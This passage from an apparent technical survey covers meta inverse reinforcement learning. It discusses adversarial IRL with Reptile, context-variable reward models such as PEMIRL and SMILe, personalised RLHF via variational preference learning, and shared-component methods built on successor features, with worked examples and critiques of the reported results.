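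These early results come from small worlds with known dynamics and simulated experts. For SpriteWorld, the researchers also computed the experts' visits in the 1,000 training tasks from the true costs, which nobody could do with recordings of real people.

### Meta-learning with adversarial IRL

Gleave and Habryka were working on the same problem at the same time and wanted a method that needs only a simulator, not a known model of the dynamics. They combined adversarial IRL with Reptile, a cheaper relative of MAML. Reptile picks a task, runs N steps of IRL from the shared start θ to reach φ_N, and moves the start part of the way there:

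$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta(\phi_N-\theta)$$

With one step (N = 1), this is ordinary joint training. With two or more, it approximates a version of MAML that ignores the second derivative. Gleave and Habryka preferred this to the squared penalty they had used in the gridworld, because the reward can be very sensitive to some network weights and almost unaffected by others.

Adversarial IRL trains a policy alongside the reward, so each task also needs a starting policy. They tried both a new random policy every time and a stored policy for each task.

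Their reported experiment uses a standard control problem from simulated robotics, a car in a valley between two hills with a flag on each. The car earns 100 points for touching the goal flag and loses 100 for touching the decoy. When the goal was always on the same side within a task, ordinary adversarial IRL was already near-optimal with a single trajectory, so meta-learning had little to improve. When the goal changed sides at random between episodes and only the flag's colour identified it, ordinary adversarial IRL could not reliably learn the task even from 100 trajectories. Meta-learning failed too, because Reptile learns from the inner method's progress, and the inner method made no consistent progress.

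Gleave and Habryka conclude that adversarial IRL works well only when optimal behaviour takes a single form. They suspect the cause is related to *mode collapse*, in which a generative network produces only one of several kinds of output. They also found that a new policy trained on the learned reward usually failed, a problem Glazer and colleagues later studied. They used one simple environment and reported the best of five runs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well meta-learning works when the inner method succeeds.

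*Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks* (2021) meta-learns the policy as well as the reward, with the aim of adapting both to a new task.

### Guarantees for new tasks

The early methods came without a proof that meta-training converges or that its result works on new tasks. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first such proofs, for a harder problem in which the learner infers an expert's constraints as well as the reward. The learner adapts the reward with a gradient step, as MandRIL does, and the constraints with an explicit penalty:

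$$\phi_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i,\qquad \eta_i=\arg\min_\eta\Big[G_i(\eta;\phi_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\eta-\omega\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here η_i describes the costs that the expert in task i avoids, ω is the shared starting point for those costs, and G_i is low when the costs explain why the expert gives up some reward.

They prove that the average gradient falls below ε, apart from approximation errors, after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many iterations. One of the approximation errors shrinks only with the square root of the number of training demonstrations per task. When the gradient is small, small changes to the starting point would not help much, but a distant starting point might still be better.

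For a new task, they bound the excess loss after adaptation by a constant times

$$\varepsilon+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}d(\mu_i,\mu_{\text{new}})+d\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mu_i,\ \mu_{\text{new}}\Big)$$

where m is the number of training tasks, μ_i records how often the expert of task i takes each action in each state, and d adds up the absolute differences. The distance d runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for experts who never do the same thing in the same place. This bound assumes that the starting point is within ε of the best possible, which the convergence theorem does not ensure.

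Suppose two past experts have nothing in common, and the new expert behaves exactly like the first. Both distance terms equal 1, even though the first task's demonstrations contain everything the learner needs. The bound therefore gets looser as the training tasks become more varied, whereas variety helped in Glazer and colleagues' experiments. A loose bound can still be correct, but this one gives little help in choosing training tasks.

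Liu and Zhu define distance by behaviour because different rewards can define the same task. By this measure, the distance between the true reward and the dawdling reward in the front yard is 0. The theorem also assumes that all tasks have the same dynamics. So it can guarantee good predictions in a familiar environment, but not that the learner has found the right reward.

They tested the method on a real drone that had to fly to a target without hitting obstacles, and on three simulated robots with added constraints. The drone had ten test tasks, with one demonstration each. The drone column gives the success rate, and the other columns give the total reward.

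| Method | Drone | Swimmer | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta-learned reward and constraints | 96% | 323 | 229 | 712 |
| Average pre-training | 71% | 199 | 157 | 312 |
| From scratch | 62% | 76 | 61 | 145 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 45% | 114 | 108 | 166 |
| Expert | 100% | 376 | 264 | 752 |

Average pre-training beat learning from scratch in all four tests, so it does not always cause negative transfer. It may do less harm when tasks rarely assign opposite values to the same object, unlike the SpriteWorld tasks. Xu and colleagues' method did worse than average pre-training here, but it was the only learner that could not represent constraints, so its scores do not show that its way of choosing a start is worse. The first three rows are a fairer comparison, and the meta-learned start clearly did best in them.

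In a second paper, *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024), the same researchers put the explicit penalty on the reward weights, which makes the Gaussian prior exact. They use it to infer a reward while the demonstration is under way. After each observed action, the learner completes the run with its current policy and compares the result with a run that the policy generates from the beginning. This lets the learner account for later consequences before it sees them.

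The learner learned the centre of the prior from 50 tasks in which a simulated robot had to hold a target speed between 0 and 3. On new targets between 1.5 and 2, the HalfCheetah learner came close to the expert's performance after seeing 40% of the demonstration. Without the learned centre, it needed more than 90%. Its final score was −215 with the centre and −387 without it, compared with −182 for the expert. The new speeds were well inside the training range, so this test does not show how well the prior works on an unusual task.

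Liu and Zhu also prove that, for linear rewards, the learner's total loss after T steps exceeds that of the best fixed reward by at most an amount proportional to log T. This guarantee is weak because their loss discounts later steps. As long as the weights stay bounded and there are finitely many actions, the total loss stays below a constant for any T, so even a learner that never updated its reward would satisfy the bound. The experiments are better evidence that the method works.

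### Alternatives to the inner gradient step

Many later methods adapt the reward without gradient steps. PEMIRL (2019) infers a hidden description of the task from a demonstration and feeds it to a shared reward network. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) applies the same idea to large populations of interacting agents.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, object that meta-IRL usually has to interact with every training environment. A company may have recordings of robots cleaning many furnished rooms but no way to recreate those rooms. Their learner gets only recordings of the old tasks, together with a few demonstrations of the new task and a chance to practise it. Its reward has two parts:

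$$R(s,a,s')=d(s,a)+\lambda\,[\,p(s)-p(s')\,]$$

The first part, d, comes from a network that takes a demonstration and a single step and estimates the probability that the step is expert behaviour for the demonstrated task. The network trains on matching pairs, on pairs from different tasks and on the agent's own steps, which count as non-expert. The second part uses p, an estimate of how many steps separate a state from the states that experts visit, to give the agent a bonus for getting closer to them. Apart from the discount factor, this bonus is potential shaping with Φ = −λp, so once p stops changing, d contains almost everything the learner has inferred about the goal.

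In mazes, block stacking and robot manipulation, the method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best of nine other methods, with the best chosen separately for each task. The agent tested was trained alongside the reward, so the result does not show whether a new agent could learn from the finished reward, which is where adversarial IRL was weak.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, give up the model of how people choose actions. They train on past tasks whose rewards are known. One network f turns a set of demonstrations into a description of the task, and another, g, uses it to predict the reward of any state:

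$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb E\Big[\big(g(s,f(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N))-R(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

With enough data, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average reward given the demonstrations. Expected return is linear in the reward, so a policy that is optimal for this average also has the highest average return over the rewards that remain possible. Inference on a new task requires no planning or simulator.

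The method can learn from clumsy demonstrations, or even gestures, as long as people behave the same way on the training tasks and the new one. Schwarzer and colleagues report near-perfect results on Shah and colleagues' test with biased demonstrators. MandRIL needs no known rewards but assumes that experts follow the maximum entropy model. Supervised inference replaces that assumption with labelled data, which may be hard to obtain for the goals people find hardest to write down.

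Large pretrained models are another source of prior knowledge, and many recent robotics methods obtain rewards by giving a vision-language model a written instruction. Schwarzer and colleagues treat this as a different problem, because an instruction specifies the task directly, whereas a few unlabelled trajectories may be ambiguous. Such models seem not to have been compared directly with gradient-based meta-IRL. A fair test would give both the same five demonstrations and no instruction. It should also include ordinary IRL with pretrained visual features, because some of MandRIL's advantage may come from learning what to look for in an image rather than how goals vary.

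## Reward models conditioned on an inferred hidden variable

MandRIL runs several steps of IRL on every new task. Supervised reward inference skips those steps but needs past tasks with known rewards. Context-based methods avoid both requirements by training two networks together on past demonstrations. An *encoder* q reads a demonstration τ and outputs a probability distribution over a *context variable* m, a hidden number or vector that describes the task. A shared reward network f then takes m as an extra input:

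$$m\sim q(m\mid\tau),\qquad r=f(s,a,m)$$

Suppose every robot operator loses 1 point per minute, but operators differ in how many points they lose per square of grass. One context variable, the loss per square m, is enough to describe this difference. In the front yard, an operator with context m takes the paved path with probability 1/(1 + e^(2 − 3m)), which gives the familiar 73% when m is 1.

The mixture models described earlier are a special case in which m can take only K values. A continuous m is better for operators who differ by degrees. Inference also takes much less computation than gradient adaptation, since a new demonstration needs only one pass through the encoder. Statisticians call this *amortised inference*, because one computationally intensive training run serves all later tasks. However, the encoder may infer the wrong m for a particular operator, and a single pass has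 no step for correcting the error.

### Why the reward network may ignore the context

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced PEMIRL, which learns both networks from demonstrations with no task labels. It builds on adversarial IRL and gives m to both the classifier and the policy:

$$C(s,a,m)=\frac{\exp f(s,a,m)}{\exp f(s,a,m)+\pi(a\mid s,m)}$$

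This alone does not make the reward depend on m. Suppose half the operators have m = 0 and take the paved path 12% of the time, while the other half have m = 2 and take it 98% of the time. The average over the whole dataset is 55%. A policy that ignores m and takes the path 55% of the time reproduces the pooled records, and a classifier that also ignores m cannot distinguish the policy's records from the operators'. Training can therefore produce one average reward for all operators.

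To prevent this, Yu and colleagues reward the model for high *mutual information* between the context and the runs that it produces:

$$I(m;\tau)=H(m)-H(m\mid\tau)$$

H(m) is the uncertainty about the context before seeing a run, and H(m | τ) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the example, the uncertainty about the operator's type starts at 1 bit. One run in the front yard removes 0.66 bits of it if the reward uses m, whereas no run removes any if the reward ignores m.

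Computing H(m | τ) exactly would require the true probability of each context given a run. The encoder supplies an approximation, which gives a lower bound:

$$I(m;\tau)\ \ge\ H(m)+\mathbb E_{m,\ \tau\sim p_f(\tau\mid m)}\big[\log q(m\mid\tau)\big]$$

The two sides are equal when the encoder is exactly right. Yu and colleagues treat H(m) as a constant and maximise the other term. Training repeats these steps:

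1. Draw two batches of demonstrations, and use the encoder to infer a context for each one.
2. For each context from the first batch, generate a run with the policy, keeping the context fixed throughout.
3. Adjust the encoder so that it recovers each context from the run generated with it.
4. Adjust the reward so that runs which reveal their context better than average earn more.
5. Adjust the reward again so that the classifier separates the second batch of demonstrations from the policy's runs.
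6. Adjust the policy so that it earns more reward.

This argument assumes that H(m) is constant, which is true only if the distribution of contexts is fixed. That distribution is unknown, so PEMIRL draws contexts from the encoder it is training. An encoder that gave every demonstration the same m would make m trivially easy to recover but would not distinguish any tasks. Yu and colleagues start from an encoder they have already trained for one-shot imitation, which probably reduces this risk.

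The bound also requires runs from the maximum entropy model, but the algorithm has only runs from its policy. Yu and colleagues' first lemma states that the two have the same distribution if the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is optimal for the current reward. The lemma no longer holds when outcomes are random, because the distribution it uses then has the flaw Gleave and Toyer warn about: it treats the agent as able to choose favourable random outcomes, which a real policy cannot do.

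### What PEMIRL achieved with one demonstration

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated control problems, giving it one demonstration of each test task. In one problem, a point had to steer around a barrier in a maze to reach a goal. In another, a four-legged "ant" had to walk forwards or backwards. After the demonstration, they moved the barrier to the other side of the maze, or shortened and disabled the ant's front legs. The table gives average returns.

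| Method | Maze | Ant | Maze, barrier moved | Ant, legs disabled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-shot imitation | −6.7 | 219 | −28.6 | −28 |
| One-shot adversarial imitation | −7.7 | 872 | −29.4 | −51 |
| PEMIRL's own policy | −7.4 | 846 | −28.9 | −47 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | – | – | −9.0 | 153 |
| Expert | −5.2 | 969 | −5.4 | 331 |

With unchanged dynamics, PEMIRL only matched the better imitator on these two problems. It did slightly better on one of two robot-arm problems and about equally well on the other. When the barrier moved, its own policy failed as badly as the imitators. A video from Yu and colleagues shows an imitator stuck against the wall. PEMIRL's advantage came entirely from having a reward to train a new policy with.

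That training took 5.4 million simulated steps in the maze and 18 million for the ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million using the true reward. One demonstration was enough to infer a useful reward, but acting on it in the changed environment required a new round of reinforcement learning. The ant result also gives little evidence about new goals, because that problem had only two tasks, forwards and backwards.

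Without the mutual information term, the return after retraining in the altered maze was −39.2, worse than that of the imitators that had never adapted. The full method scored −14.1 here, but its return in the main test was −9.0 for what appears to be the same set-up. This gap is several times the reported variation between runs, so the results may be sensitive to details of training. The number of context variables mattered less, with returns between −10.6 and −15.4 for one, three or five variables. When Yu and colleagues added random errors of about 1 cm to each movement in a 60 by 100 cm maze, the return was −17.4, compared with −30.6 for the best imitator, so a small violation of the lemma's assumption did little harm.

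### Using task labels to learn contexts

*SMILe* (Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) avoids the mutual information term by grouping the training demonstrations by task. Its classifier takes as input a step and a context made from other demonstrations of the same task. It can learn to reject behaviour that suits a different task, because that behaviour never appears with this context in the demonstrations.

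The classifier trains the encoder, and the policy uses the resulting contexts without changing them. SMILe also stores and reuses the policy's earlier runs for each task, which avoids much of the simulation that adversarial IRL normally requires. It can learn from recordings of states without the expert's actions.

In SMILe's first test, HalfCheetah had to match a demonstrated speed. With four demonstrations per training task, SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.93 for a network trained to copy the expert's actions given the same kind of context. Even with 64 demonstrations per task, the copying network missed by 0.47. A version of the copying method that could repeatedly query an expert for the correct action did slightly better than SMILe when both had 64 demonstrations (0.08 against 0.10).

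Another test required the learner to combine several demonstrations. An ant saw two lists of four numbers and had to walk to one of two places, depending on a hidden rule that differed between tasks. SMILe chose correctly in 68% of episodes. The copying network learned to walk to the targets but chose correctly in 50%, no better than guessing.

SMILe produces a policy, but not a reward that can train a new policy. Its classifier has no separate reward component, and once the policy matches the expert, the best classifier gives every step a probability C of one half, so the training reward, log C − log(1 − C), is zero everywhere. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that methods that recover only the policy are more accurately called imitation learning.

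An inferred context can also describe the demonstrator's dynamics instead of its goal. In one test of SMILe, every simulated walker had the same task but a different body, and the learner had to infer how to move from one demonstration. SMILe closed 71% of the gap between a policy trained on the standard body and experts trained separately on each body, so the context had to carry information about the dynamics. If a dataset mixes different bodies and different goals, two demonstrations can have different contexts even though their demonstrators have the same goal.

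### Contexts for parts of a task

A single context for a whole run describes the final goal but not the stages leading to it. In *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yoo and Seo (2022) infer a new context c_t at every step, so that reaching for a block and lifting it can have different rewards. They first train the encoder to represent unlabelled demonstrations as sequences of sub-tasks, then learn the reward and policy by adversarial IRL.

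They also encourage the policy to keep its options open. For each state s and sub-task c, they estimate *empowerment*, the largest possible mutual information between an action and the next state:

$$\Phi(s,c)=\max\ I(a;s'\mid s,c)$$

If a robot's four actions lead to four different places, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner where two of the actions leave it in place, there are only three outcomes, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Yoo and Seo use empowerment, Φ, as the potential in a shaping term and as a policy constraint, to keep the policy from overfitting the demonstrations.

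The method succeeded in 97% of trials at picking up and placing a block, compared with 82% for the best of three other methods. On ten mixed robot tasks, the figures were 82% and 46%. On five tasks that differed from those in the demonstrations, they were 98% and 72% after the agent had practised the new tasks. The method showed no clear gain on two simple walking and hopping problems. Yoo and Seo did not compare it with PEMIRL or SMILe, so the results do not isolate the benefit of changing the context during a run.

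*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) combines a context m for the whole task with a skill z_t for each step. A high-level policy chooses the skill, and a low-level policy chooses the action. The method, MH-AIRL, treats the previous skill as part of the state and the next skill as part of the action, so adversarial IRL applies with little change. It learns from unlabelled demonstrations by alternating between sampling the hidden contexts and skills and updating the networks.

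It uses mutual information to connect runs with m, as PEMIRL does. For the skills it uses *directed information*, which respects the order of events:

$$I(\tau\to z\mid m)=\sum_t I(\tau_{0:t};\,z_t\mid z_{0:t-1},m)$$

Each term measures how much the run so far reveals about the current skill, given the earlier skills and the task. Ordinary mutual information would also include what later events reveal, which an agent cannot use when choosing the current skill.

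The tests had several stages. HalfCheetah, for example, had to reach half its target speed, stop, and then reach the full target speed. The kitchen tasks each required four chores in a given order, and people provided the demonstrations. The table gives average total rewards on test tasks.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Kitchen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MH-AIRL | 293 | 358 | 1,531 | 353 |
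| Plain adversarial imitation instead of adversarial IRL | 211 | 269 | 1,065 | 212 |
| MH-AIRL without a task context | 127 | 225 | 534 | 84 |
| Expert | 377 | 400 | 1,593 | 400 |

The large drop without a task context confirms that skills alone are not enough, because the agent then learns one average policy for all the tasks. MH-AIRL also beat PEMIRL and SMILe on all four problems, with larger margins on the ant and kitchen tasks. But it received the context variable for each test task directly, so the scores measure how well it acts on a known context, not how well it infers one from a demonstration.

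In a separate test with 100 goals on an open square, MH-AIRL found four skills, one for each direction of movement. Reusing these skills greatly sped up learning in new rooms and mazes, where the environment supplied a reward only for reaching the goal. The system's five networks needed careful tuning to train together.

### Inferring a user's context from comparisons

The same model can infer what a person wants from their answers to questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Usually, one reward model serves everybody. If 60% of users always prefer detailed answers and 40% always prefer short ones, no single reward can predict more than 60% of their choices. A reward that knew each user's taste could predict all of them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences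 with Reward Features* (2025) gives the general form, where p_h is the probability that user h prefers the first response:

$$\mathbb E_h\big[\max(p_h,1-p_h)\big]\ \ge\ \max\big(\mathbb E_h[p_h],\,1-\mathbb E_h[p_h]\big)$$

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* concentrates on the harder problem of users who were absent from the training data.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a context for each user from a few comparisons. The probability that a user with context m prefers A to B is a softmax over the two rewards:

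$$p(A\succ B\mid m)=\frac{e^{r(A,m)}}{e^{r(A,m)}+e^{r(B,m)}}$$

The encoder reads a user's comparisons D_h and outputs a Gaussian distribution over m. Training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{m\sim q}\big[\log p(\text{answers}\mid m)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(m\mid D_h)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The first term favours contexts that predict the user's answers. The second, weighted by β, keeps the distribution of contexts close to a standard Gaussian, so that the encoder does not infer detailed preferences from only a few answers. The only extra data needed is a record of which answers came from the same person.

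A user's answer shows which option they prefer but gives little information about how strongly they prefer it, so the learned rewards can have very different scales for different users. This makes it hard to train one policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace a state's reward with the average probability that the user prefers it to other states, a number between 0 and 1. For a perfectly consistent user, this amounts to a ranking and discards the strength of each preference.

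Because the encoder also outputs its uncertainty about m, the learner can ask the questions whose answers should reveal the most about it. In simulated control problems, this halved the number of questions needed to reach the same performance.

In an experiment with language models, Poddar and colleagues simulated one user who values helpfulness and another who values honesty. With GPT-2, the context model predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a single reward. With Llama 2, the figures were 76.4% and 47.2%. The researchers had removed the pairs of responses on which both users agreed, so a single reward could hardly do better than 50%. The gain would be smaller in ordinary use, where people agree about many responses. With four simulated users, who sometimes agreed with one another, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

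### When the user's context carries no information

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that variational preference learning often stops using the context, which they call *posterior collapse*. PEMIRL's mutual information term is meant to prevent the same failure.

The training objective helps to explain why the inferred context can fail to separate users. A context that reliably separates two equally common types of user adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the KL term. Suppose that knowing the type raises the log-probability of each answer by only 0.02. Eight answers then raise the log-likelihood by 0.16, which is less than the KL penalty when β = 1, so the objective favours a context that barely separates the users. Kim and Kim also blame noisy answers and powerful reward networks, which can predict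 most choices from the text alone.

Their test for collapse reverses every answer that a user gave and runs the encoder again. If the context hardly changes, it contains nothing about the user's taste. On a simple dataset about pets, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters passed this test, and one with 8 billion failed. When the context worked, its mean roughly changed sign and its variance stayed the same. Kim and Kim therefore add a penalty that pushes the encoder towards this pattern:

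$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

Here μ is the mean of the context, ℓ is the logarithm of its variance, and η weights the second part. The penalty, a more flexible distribution over contexts, and a reward network that adjusts how much it relies on them together reduced collapse and improved predictions. The reversed user is artificial, though, because reversing every answer also reverses preferences that everybody shares. For example, a user who dislikes long answers and spelling mistakes becomes one who likes both. The penalty makes the context respond to the answers, but the context may still mix personal taste with common standards.

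A context can also fail because of where it enters the reward model. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), the printed formula adds f(m) to the scores of options A and B, but f(m) does not depend on what the options contain. Taken literally, the formula can represent a user who tends to choose the first option but not one who prefers short answers.

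*VISTA* (2026) infers people's values from a few survey answers and adopts Kim and Kim's penalty. It judges its settings by comparing results when each user keeps their own context with results when contexts are shuffled between users. If shuffling makes no difference, the contexts are useless, however well the model predicts answers overall. Because one encoder for the whole population may describe some individuals poorly, VISTA also brings back some gradient adaptation. It holds the prediction network fixed and adjusts each user's context for 100 steps to fit that user's answers.

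### One demonstration, two possible contexts

Suppose a recording stops before the robot reaches its destination, and the run fits a delivery to the left door (m = −1) and one to the right door (m = +1) equally well. PEMIRL trains its encoder to maximise log q(m | τ), and the Gaussian that does this best for the run has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 38% of its samples fall within half a unit of 0, closer to the midpoint than to either door, and these samples may not correspond to any real task.

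Even if the encoder could represent both doors, the robot would still have to decide where to leave the parcel. Suppose each door is equally likely to be correct, and the reward is 1 at the correct door, 0 at the wrong one, and 0.7 on a porch between them, whichever door is correct. PEMIRL samples one context and acts on it, so it would choose the correct door half the time and earn 0.5 on average. SMILe would do the same, because its objective trains the policy to reproduce the mix of expert behavior that fits the context. A robot that maximized the average reward over both contexts would choose the porch, because the porch is worth 0.7 and each door is worth 0.5.

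Combining several pieces of evidence can also make a model too confident. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) turns each of a user's comparisons into a Gaussian and multiplies the Gaussians together. If two comparisons give Gaussians with means of −1 and +1, each with a variance of 1, the product has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. The model therefore becomes more certain about the user's taste even though the comparisons disagree, and its estimate matches neither of them.

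The safest remedy is another demonstration or question that separates the contexts. Poddar and colleagues' pets dataset has two users who rank four animals and disagree only about the middle two. Only one of the six possible pairs reveals which user is answering, so four pairs chosen at random would include it only about half the time. The model still scored 100% on the full dataset, so its context questions were probably more informative than random pairs.

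### Tasks outside the training range

PEMIRL's problem definition assumes that training and test tasks come from the same distribution. SMILe trained on speeds from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1 and tested on the midpoints between them. Its navigation test goals also lay between training goals on a circle. These experiments show that the methods can interpolate between familiar tasks, but do not test them on tasks unlike those in training.

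Suppose the training operators lose between 0 and 4 points per square of grass, and a new operator gains 1 point per square. An encoder that has learned the training population exactly can never infer a loss m below 0, and more demonstrations only make it more certain that m is close to 0. The robot then chooses between a path that takes 2 minutes and a detour that takes 4 minutes and crosses 3 squares of grass. The operator's true returns are −2 for the path and −4 + 3 = −1 for the detour, so the detour is better. With m = 0 the returns are −2 and −4, so the robot takes the path. The expected value difference is 1, no matter how many demonstrations the operator gives. A real encoder might output a negative value, but its training gives no reason to expect that value to be correct.

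Gradient adaptation of the reward has no such hard limit, because the reward can keep moving away from its starting point as long as the demonstrations support the change. Adjusting the context by gradient steps, as VISTA does, can also take m below 0. But this helps only if the reward network gives sensible rewards there, and it cannot add a motive that the network never learned. For example, if an operator avoids the lawn because a dog sleeps on it, the learner will probably infer a strong dislike of grass, and the robot will keep off the lawn after the dog has gone.

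## Building rewards from shared components

PEMIRL's reward network can combine a context with a state in any way that it can compute. A *factor model* is more restrictive. All N tasks share k *reward components*, φ₁ to φ_k, and the reward of task i is a weighted sum of them:

$$R_i(s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a),\qquad k\ll N$$

Specifying a separate reward for each of 128 tasks over 1,000 state-action pairs requires 128,000 numbers. If each reward is instead a weighted sum of four shared components, the components and weights together require 4 × (1,000 + 128) = 4,512 numbers.

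Grouping demonstrations by intention is the special case in which each task has a weight of 1 on one component and 0 on the others. Suppose 100 operators each trade minutes against squares of grass at a different rate. A mixture model needs 100 groups to describe them exactly, whereas a factor model needs two components. But learned components, like Ashwood and colleagues' goal maps, are not unique, so a component may not match anything anyone wants.

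Ziebart and colleagues already used a weighted sum of features in their taxi model, but they chose the features by hand. Learning the components as well as the weights is harder. ELIRL learns both online, as tasks arrive one after another, while the methods described here learn from a fixed set of tasks.

### Successor features

A weighted sum lets a learner reuse planning as well as rewards. The *successor features* of a policy π are the totals of each component that the policy expects to collect from now on:

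$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

Once the learner knows these totals, it can value the policy under any new weights w with one multiplication per component.

Suppose a robot has to cross the front yard and then the back yard, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. A cautious operator always takes the paved path, which takes 10 minutes in total and crosses no grass. A hasty operator always takes the short cut, which takes 4 minutes in total and crosses 6 squares of grass. For a user who loses 1 point per minute and 1 point per square, both trips are worth −10.

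The robot can do better than either operator if at each step it compares the results of taking each action and then following each known policy. In the front yard, its best option is to take the path and then behave like the hasty operator, which takes 6 minutes and crosses 3 squares, for a total reward of −9. In the back yard, the short cut is worth −5 and the path −6, so the robot takes the short cut and earns −9 in total. This procedure, called *generalised policy improvement*, never does worse than the best known policy if the successor features are accurate, but it may miss the best policy for the new weights.

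### Components from demonstrations

Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, learn shared components from recordings that contain no rewards. Each recording must identify the demonstrator who made it, but not that person's goal. The learner alternates between two steps:

1. For each demonstrator, adjust the successor features ψ and the weights w until a softmax over ψ·w gives high probability to the recorded actions.
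2. Adjust the shared components φ, together with the successor features, until ψ now equals φ plus γ times ψ at the next step.

Reinforcement learning normally starts from known features and learns their future totals. The second step works backwards from the totals to the features, so Filos and colleagues call it *inverse temporal difference learning*. It needs no simulator. They prove that the learned features explain the demonstrations but are determined only up to potential shaping, so sharing components does not remove that ambiguity.

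New agents trained on the inferred rewards earned 92% as much reward as agents trained on the true rewards at a simulated roundabout, 77% in a grid of coloured coins and 35% in a fruit-collecting video game. Agents trained by adversarial imitation earned 77%, 73% and 31%, and those trained to copy actions earned 81%, 69% and 37%. These are averages of three runs, and the small differences in the video game are within the reported errors. In the coin grid, the first three components responded mainly to red, green and yellow coins.

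PsiPhi-learning, the full algorithm, gives the learner a task of its own with observed rewards. The learner applies generalised policy improvement to its own successor features and those of the demonstrators. In the coin grid, it earned the maximum reward after one episode of a new task, whereas a rival imitation method needed 100 episodes. It fitted its new weights to the rewards it received in that episode rather than inferring them from a single demonstration.

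Filos and colleagues also bound the value that the learner loses on a new task with weights w′. If all its estimates are exact, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\,\phi_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\ \min_j\lVert w'-w_j\rVert$$

where w_j are the demonstrators' weights and φ_max limits the size of the components. No policy can lose more than 2φ_max‖w′‖/(1 − γ) anyway, so the bound is useful only if some demonstrator's weights are closer to w′ than zero is. The components may therefore describe a new reward perfectly while the stored policies remain a poor guide to it.

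### Components from practice

Filos and colleagues found that the components improved when the learner also practised tasks of its own with known rewards. At the roundabout, it predicted about 80% of other agents' withheld actions from demonstrations alone, and about 95% with this practice added. *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) makes such practice the main source of components. Its method, BASIS, first uses reinforcement learning on several tasks with known rewards, which requires a simulator but no expert.

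This pre-training produces components φ, successor features ψ and one set of weights w per task. Given demonstrations of a new task, BASIS starts from the average weights and adjusts w and ψ to make the recorded actions probable, while keeping ψ consistent with φ. The inferred reward is φ·w. BASIS has to adjust ψ because the pre-trained successor features belong to policies for other goals.

In one test, a simulated agent practised collecting one type of fruit per task. The demonstrator then collected 80% red fruit and 20% orange, a mixture absent from the practice tasks. The other two tests used highway and roundabout driving with new combinations of speed, lane and following distance. In all three tests, BASIS lost less value than two single-task methods and a version of itself pre-trained on demonstrations instead of rewards. It surpassed their final results with less than a third as many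 demonstrations.

After 10,000 demonstrations in the fruit test, the BASIS policy was still far from the expert's, with a value difference of 15 compared with the expert's total reward of 40. Abdulhai and colleagues report that BASIS learned to predict the reward itself much faster, with the lowest error after 100 demonstrations of fruit picking and after a single demonstration of driving. That measure favours BASIS because it learns the scale of the true rewards in pre-training, while a rival's equivalent reward on another scale would count as an error. The average starting weights may also explain some of the accuracy after one demonstration.

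Removing either the pre-training or the successor features made the results worse. Even without pre-training, the method matched or beat all three competing methods on the fruit-picking and highway tasks, so pre-training was not the only source of its advantage there. Abdulhai and colleagues note that someone has to design pre-training tasks relevant to the demonstrations.

### Behaviour foundation models

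A *behaviour foundation model* goes further and prepares policies for a whole family of rewards before anyone specifies a task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a model that gives near-optimal policies for any reward in one environment with little or no further computation. Such models often learn the *successor measure*, the discounted number of future visits to each set of states X:

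$$M^\pi(X\mid s,a)=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_{t+1}\in X\mid s,a)$$

Suppose γ is 0.9, and a robot's next two steps are on the lawn and its third is at the door. Its discounted visits are 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to the lawn and 0.81 to the door. If the reward is 6 at the door and −1 on the lawn, the total is 4.86 − 1.9 = 2.96. If the lawn's reward is −3 instead, the total is −0.84. The discounted visits are the same in both cases, so the model needs to learn them only once.

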